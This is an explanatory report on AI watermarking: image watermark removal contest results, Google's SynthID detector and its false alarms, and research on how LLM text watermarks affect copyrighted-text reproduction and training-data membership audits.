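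The organisers received 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. Ding, An and colleagues (2025), in *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*, write that the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of images on average, while keeping visual quality high. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, report that the winning team left a detectable watermark on 3.7% of images in the beige-box track and 4.3% in the black-box track.

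StegaStamp, the most robust watermark in the earlier benchmark, did badly. Of the 300 beige-box images, 150 carried a modified version of it. The winners' 3.7% corresponds to 11 of the 300 images, so even if all 11 carried StegaStamp, the detector found the mark in only about 7% of the 150. The fifth-placed team reports in *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) that it removed the mark from all 150. A few months earlier, StegaStamp's detection rate after regeneration had been 94%. The rate fell because the entrants knew what they were attacking and had weeks to prepare, while the benchmark used general-purpose alterations that weren't designed for StegaStamp.

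Hiding the type of watermark doesn't seem to have helped much either, since the winners did almost as well without being told which one they faced. The comparison is rough because the two tracks used different images and watermarks. Entrants could also check their scores up to five times a day, which is more feedback than an attacker gets when a company keeps its detector private.

The organisers' main lesson was that the winners tailored their attacks to the watermark. The black-box images also included what the University of Maryland calls "complex compositions", which probably means several watermarks in one image. If so, the test included the combination of watermarks that An and colleagues had recommended as a defence, and it didn't stop the best teams.

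The contest measured how well skilled specialists could remove watermarks, not how many watermarks would survive among ordinary users who never try to remove them. The benchmark's compression and cropping figures are more relevant to ordinary use.

### Huang's purpose and Feizi's doubts

Huang said the contest's aim was to unearth watermarks' "vulnerabilities and weaknesses", and the university's headline presents it as a way to improve them. The impact statement in *WAVES* justifies publishing research that could help people remove watermarks on the same grounds, that designers need to know where their schemes fail. Much of computer security works this way, but the approach depends on someone building a better version and companies replacing the weaker one.

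Feizi was blunter, telling *Wired* in October 2023 that no reliable watermarking existed at that point and that his group had broken every scheme it tried. An and colleagues tested one of the group's attacks in their benchmark and found it highly effective against Tree-Ring but useless against Stable Signature and StegaStamp. They also thought it unrealistic against a company that marks all its output, because the attacker needs unmarked images from the same generator. So in early 2024 it was reasonable to argue that Feizi had overstated the problem.

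The contest weakened that case considerably. Feizi and Huang are both among the technical report's nineteen authors, so they don't dispute what happened. Feizi's description was close to right for determined attackers and the watermarks of 2024. Huang's approach assumes that it need not hold for later designs.

### SynthID in use

Google's SynthID, a later design, puts an invisible mark in AI-generated images, and there are versions for video, audio and text. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining SynthID* that Google intends the mark to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. Google says more than 180 billion items carried it by October 2026 (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026).

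*SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's paper on SynthID's image watermark, describes a separate encoder that adds the mark to the finished image, which puts it in the same broad family as StegaStamp. Google chose this design because it works with any image generator, although the encoder must then meet what the paper calls "stringent constraints on quality and efficiency". Cao and colleagues instead class SynthID as a watermark that the generator adds while making the image.

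SynthID might not fail as StegaStamp did, despite their similarity. Google considered a wide range of attacks when training its own system, and the StegaStamp entrants could practise on a public version of the watermark. *SynthID-Image* reports state-of-the-art results, but only for one variant of the system, so it doesn't show how well the watermarks on those 180 billion items would withstand specialists who had several weeks to attack them.

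On 7 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID detector to the public. The tool covers marks from four companies (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*), and Google's partners include OpenAI and Nvidia. Apple's models will follow "soon" (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models*). As with any watermark detector, a negative result doesn't show that a person made the image. Google also bars bulk queries, which makes the tool less useful to researchers who want to measure its error rates but also denies attackers rapid feedback that would help them refine a removal method.

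The first public problem with the detector was false alarms. Two weeks after the launch, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, reported that it had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted the images denied it. Google then updated the detector, which suggests that the tool was at least partly at fault. The denials alone don't prove that the labels were wrong, because someone can edit a genuine photograph with an AI tool without thinking of the result as AI-made.

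Five cases can't establish a false positive rate unless we also know how many unmarked photographs people have checked. But at this scale, the rate has to be far lower than the 0.1% that Huang's group used. If people check ten million unmarked photographs, even a rate of one in a million produces ten false alarms. People are especially likely to check pictures that politicians post, so a few errors can do a lot of harm.

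## Does watermarking a language model help or hinder copyright enforcement?

Copyright disputes over AI concern who made a work, whether a model reproduces protected text, and whether a company trained the model on protected text. *WAVES* mentions protecting creative ownership as one reason to want robust image watermarks. Text watermarks help much less with ownership. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the mark in Claude's output shows only that Claude was probably involved. It carries no information about the user, author or owner.

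Huang's group found that a watermark can make a language model less likely to copy protected text, but can also make it harder to find out whether the model trained on that text. She is the last of nine authors on the paper, *Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation* (Panaitescu-Liess, Che and colleagues, 2024).

### How a green list changes a model's choices

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities, with each token's share proportional to e raised to the power of its score. A green-list watermark changes the scores before that conversion. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues at Maryland published in 2023, the system takes three steps for each new token:

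1. It combines the previous token with a secret key to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
2. It adds a fixed amount δ, the strength of the watermark, to the score of every green token.
3. It converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token.

The detector uses the key to rebuild the lists, then counts the green tokens. If each list holds half the vocabulary, about half the tokens in ordinary text are green, while marked text has noticeably more. The group also tested Unigram-Watermark, which keeps one split for the whole text so that the mark survives paraphrasing better.

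Adding δ multiplies a green token's odds against any red token by e^δ. This factor is about 7 when δ is 2 and about 22,000 when δ is 10, the value the group used in most of its experiments.

Suppose a model has memorised a sentence and gives the correct next word a 90% probability, with the other 10% split evenly between green and red words. At a watermark strength of 10, the correct word's probability rises to about 95% if it is green, but falls to 0.08% if it is red. About half the words in a memorised passage will be red, so the small gains on green words can't offset the losses on red ones.

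A "hard" version of the scheme bans red tokens altogether. The model can then output an exact copy of a 100-token passage only if every token in it is green, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ for a random key. Even with a billion protected passages, the chance that the model could reproduce any of them is below 10⁻²¹. But this bound covers only exact copies, and a model could still produce the passage with a few words changed. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues cite earlier work on a filter that blocked every verbatim copy, but users could get around it by asking for the text in a different style.

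### How much less likely does copying become?

The group measured the effect with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a passage of n tokens to which the model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If every token has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. The probability of a passage of n tokens is the perplexity raised to the power −n, so a modest rise in perplexity makes a long passage much less probable.

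The first tests used WikiMIA, a set of short Wikipedia passages, as a stand-in for copyrighted text. The group kept only the passages that its models had very likely seen in training. On Llama-30B, Unigram-Watermark raised the lowest perplexity among the 32-word passages by a factor of 5.1. Over 32 tokens, that increase makes a passage about 4 × 10²² (5.1³²) times less likely.

Most passages were extremely unlikely to appear even without a watermark, so that figure is less impressive than it looks. A passage with an original perplexity of 5 has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²³ before watermarking. Protection matters for passages that a model has memorized so well that it would otherwise reproduce them.

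The group therefore fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-7B, on 512-word book excerpts, repeating one of them up to 50 times. The table shows how many times less likely the model was to generate that excerpt from its first 100 words with the Maryland watermark than without it. Each figure is the smallest reduction in 20 runs.

| Copies in the training data | Strength 2 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
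| 1 | 4 × 10⁵⁷ | 5 × 10³¹³ | 3 × 10⁸⁶⁰ |
| 10 | 2 × 10³⁴ | 4 × 10²¹³ | 7 × 10⁷³¹ |
| 20 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁷¹ | 1 × 10³⁸⁸ |
| 50 | 4 | 7 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹⁹⁹ |

At a strength of 2, the watermark fails to prevent copying where it is most likely. A model that would recite the most-repeated excerpt 60% of the time without the watermark would still recite it 15% of the time with it. When a model is 99.9% sure of a word and the word is red, a strength of 2 lowers the word's probability only to 99.6%, while a strength of 10 lowers it to about 8%.

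A strength of 10 is high compared with the 2 that Milis, Sander and colleagues used for the Maryland scheme in tests published in October 2026 (*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*). Huang's group found that as watermarks got stronger, copying fell much faster than the quality of freely generated text, and considered the loss of quality moderate. But it measured quality by perplexity on texts of up to 42 tokens, which is weak evidence of how a whole essay or article would read.

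### Does the effect come from the watermark?

The group also changed the scores at random, with the same strength but without a watermark. On Llama-30B, this made the lowest perplexity 5.0 times as high, compared with 4.3 times for the Maryland scheme and 5.1 times for Unigram-Watermark. Across the study's five models, random changes worked about as well as watermarks on the three larger ones and somewhat less well on the two smaller ones. So the protection comes mostly from disturbing the model's scores, and a company wouldn't need a watermark to get it.

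Other watermarks are designed to avoid this disturbance. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) defines a watermark as unbiased, or distortion-free, if the probability of each possible next token, averaged over all keys, stays the same as without the watermark. Milis and colleagues report that companies use this kind in production.

Claude's watermark is a version of Google's SynthID-Text. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes how SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, in which a key determines which token wins each round. If the model is certain of the next word, all the candidates are the same and the tournament changes nothing. Anthropic's example is a sentence about Newton's most famous work that has reached "Principia", where the only right next word is "Mathematica".

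A memorised novel is a long run of words like that. A distortion-free watermark should therefore do little to stop a model from reciting it and leave little trace in the recited text. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues didn't test such a watermark, but they don't expect it to prevent copying.

Commercial language models can still reproduce copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered almost all of some copyrighted books, although most attempts yielded 10% of a book or less. The European duty to mark AI text is unlikely to reduce this copying while providers use distortion-free watermarks. Some providers may hardly mark text at all. OpenAI's watermarking focused mainly on images and audio in August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

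### Finding out what a model trained on

AI companies often keep their training data secret. Membership inference is a way of guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in that data. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried five versions:

- Perplexity: a model should find a text more predictable if it has seen it before.
- Smaller Ref compares the model's perplexity with that of a smaller model, to allow for texts that any model would find easy.
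- Lowercase compares it with the perplexity of the same text without capital letters.
- Zlib compares it with how far a standard compression program can shrink the text.
- Min-K% Prob looks only at the least likely tokens, on the theory that an unseen text contains more surprises.

They ran these on Llama-30B, Llama-13B, GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia-2.8B and OPT-2.7B, which are all old models now. WikiMIA treats passages from Wikipedia pages written before 2017 as seen and passages from pages written after the start of 2023 as unseen. BookMIA does the same with books, treating those first published in or after 2023 as unseen.

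A green-list watermark changes a word's probability for reasons unrelated to training, so a passage from the training data that contains many red words can look as if it wasn't in that data.

The largest fall in AUROC was 16.4 points, from 70.5% to 54.1%, for Smaller Ref on Llama-13B. It occurred when the smaller comparison model also had a watermark, with a different random seed. With an unmarked comparison model, which an auditor would presumably prefer, the fall was 4.2 points. Among the other four tests, the largest fall was 12.8 points, for Lowercase on GPT-NeoX-20B. (The paper gives 14.2, but this doesn't match the two AUROCs it reports, 68.2% and 55.4%.)

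Many drops were much smaller. For Llama-30B on the longest WikiMIA passages, scores fell by 1.4 points with the perplexity test, 1.3 with Min-K% Prob and 0.7 with Zlib. On BookMIA, the model's Min-K% Prob score fell by only 0.1. Results typically varied by a point or more between random seeds, so the smallest differences may be noise.

The group concludes from these findings that watermarking can be a "double-edged sword for copyright regulators", because it discourages copying but makes illegal training harder to detect. A government that required watermarks to label AI text could unintentionally make copyright audits harder.

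### What an auditor would need

The group also devised a correction for Min-K% Prob. The auditor divides the probability of each green token by e^δ to undo the watermark's boost, then runs the test as usual. This raised the AUROC in 95% of comparisons, by up to 4.8 points. In the best case, OPT-2.7B on 128-word passages, the watermark had lowered the AUROC from 64.3% to 59.2%, and the correction raised it to 64.0%.

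The correction is approximate. A model turns scores into probabilities by dividing by a total over the whole vocabulary, and the method assumes that this total stays roughly constant. In the earlier example of a word with a 90% probability, the total is about 19 times larger when the word is green than when it is red. Min-K% Prob avoids much of this error because it uses only unlikely tokens, which contribute little to the total.

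To apply the correction, an auditor needs the model's probability for every token in the suspect text and full knowledge of the watermark, including its strength and which tokens are green at each step. Access to a watermark detector isn't enough. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, for instance, describes a detector that the company offers in private preview to regulators, independent researchers and some other organisations, but the tool only checks whether a text carries Claude's mark.

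Companies also have good reason to keep the key secret, since someone who has it can work out which words to change to remove or forge a mark. It may be easier to give an auditor confidential access to an unmarked copy of the model, which Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues mention as an alternative. A distortion-free watermark may leave nothing to correct if the auditor can see the model's probabilities before the key affects the choice of token.

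### Do membership tests work at all?

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, challenge the datasets behind these results. Because the seen and unseen texts come from different years, a test can separate them by date or topic without detecting what a model trained on. Das and colleagues built a classifier that only counts words, without using a language model. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's older passages, while the best published membership test identified 43.2%. On BookMIA its AUROC was 91.4%, against 88.0% for the best membership test. They name the paper from Huang's group among the research that relied on flawed datasets.

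Citing this criticism, the group ran one cleaner experiment. It took BookMIA excerpts that none of its models had seen, fine-tuned Llama-7B on a random half, and measured how well the tests distinguished the two halves. Without a watermark, three of the tests scored between 58.5% and 59.7%. A watermark of strength 10 lowered those scores by 1.4 to 3.6 points, and the correction recovered 0.9 points for Min-K% Prob. The flawed datasets therefore don't fully explain the interference, but in this experiment it was small and affected tests that were already weak.

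Fine-tuning on a few books is also an easier case than pre-training on a large part of the web. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared texts a model had already seen partway through pre-training with texts it had not yet seen. The data were in random order, so the two groups should not have differed systematically in other ways. On Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six tests did significantly better than guessing. Three of the six were the perplexity test (in a form based on the model's loss), Zlib and Min-K% Prob, which had scored between 68% and 71% for Huang's group on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Much of that earlier success probably came from differences between old and new Wikipedia articles. If so, part of the drop in scores under watermarking shows only that the tests became worse at telling old articles from new ones.

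Other recent results are slightly better for membership inference. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) carefully matched seen and unseen texts and tried 18 tests on models of up to 32 billion parameters. The best test averaged an AUROC of 68%. Deliberately mismatching the texts moved scores by as much as 42 points. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a method that needs much more computation because it compares the target with 128 models trained on different samples of the data. It clearly beat guessing, but its AUROC stayed below 70% under typical training conditions.

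Even a much better test might not convince a court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can establish such a test's false positive rate. The accuser would have to know how the model would have behaved if the company had left the text out of the training data, and an outsider can't retrain a commercial model to find out.

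### Stronger proof of training

Zhang and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that avoid this problem. One is a random code that a publisher adds to an article before putting it online. A nine-digit code has a billion possible values. Suppose the model assigns the real code a higher probability than all but 999 of the others. If the model hadn't trained on the article, the chance of the code ranking that high would be at most 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. Nobody has to retrain the model to calculate this chance, because the publisher chose the code at random.

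Copyright owners can also watermark their own text before AI companies collect it. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) invented a dessert called Heritage Pie, wrote documents saying it comes from Argentina, and trained models on them. Someone can later test a model by asking where the pie comes from, even if the company doesn't reveal token probabilities. In the main experiments, which used small models, the signal became statistically significant for documents of every length once there were at least 256 of them, less than 0.1% of the training data. It weakened as the rest of the data grew. *Leave No TRACE* uses SynthID-Text to mark a dataset so that the owner can look for the mark in the output of a model trained on it. Neither method helps with unmarked books that companies have already collected.

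The third kind of evidence comes from getting the model to recite a long passage, which it would be very unlikely to do without having trained on it. With this evidence, the conflict that Huang's group describes doesn't depend on the disputed membership tests. A green-list watermark of strength 10 would prevent the recitation, so the copyright owner would lose their best evidence even though the company had trained on the text. The distortion-free watermarks that companies now use do little to prevent copying, so they should leave that evidence available.
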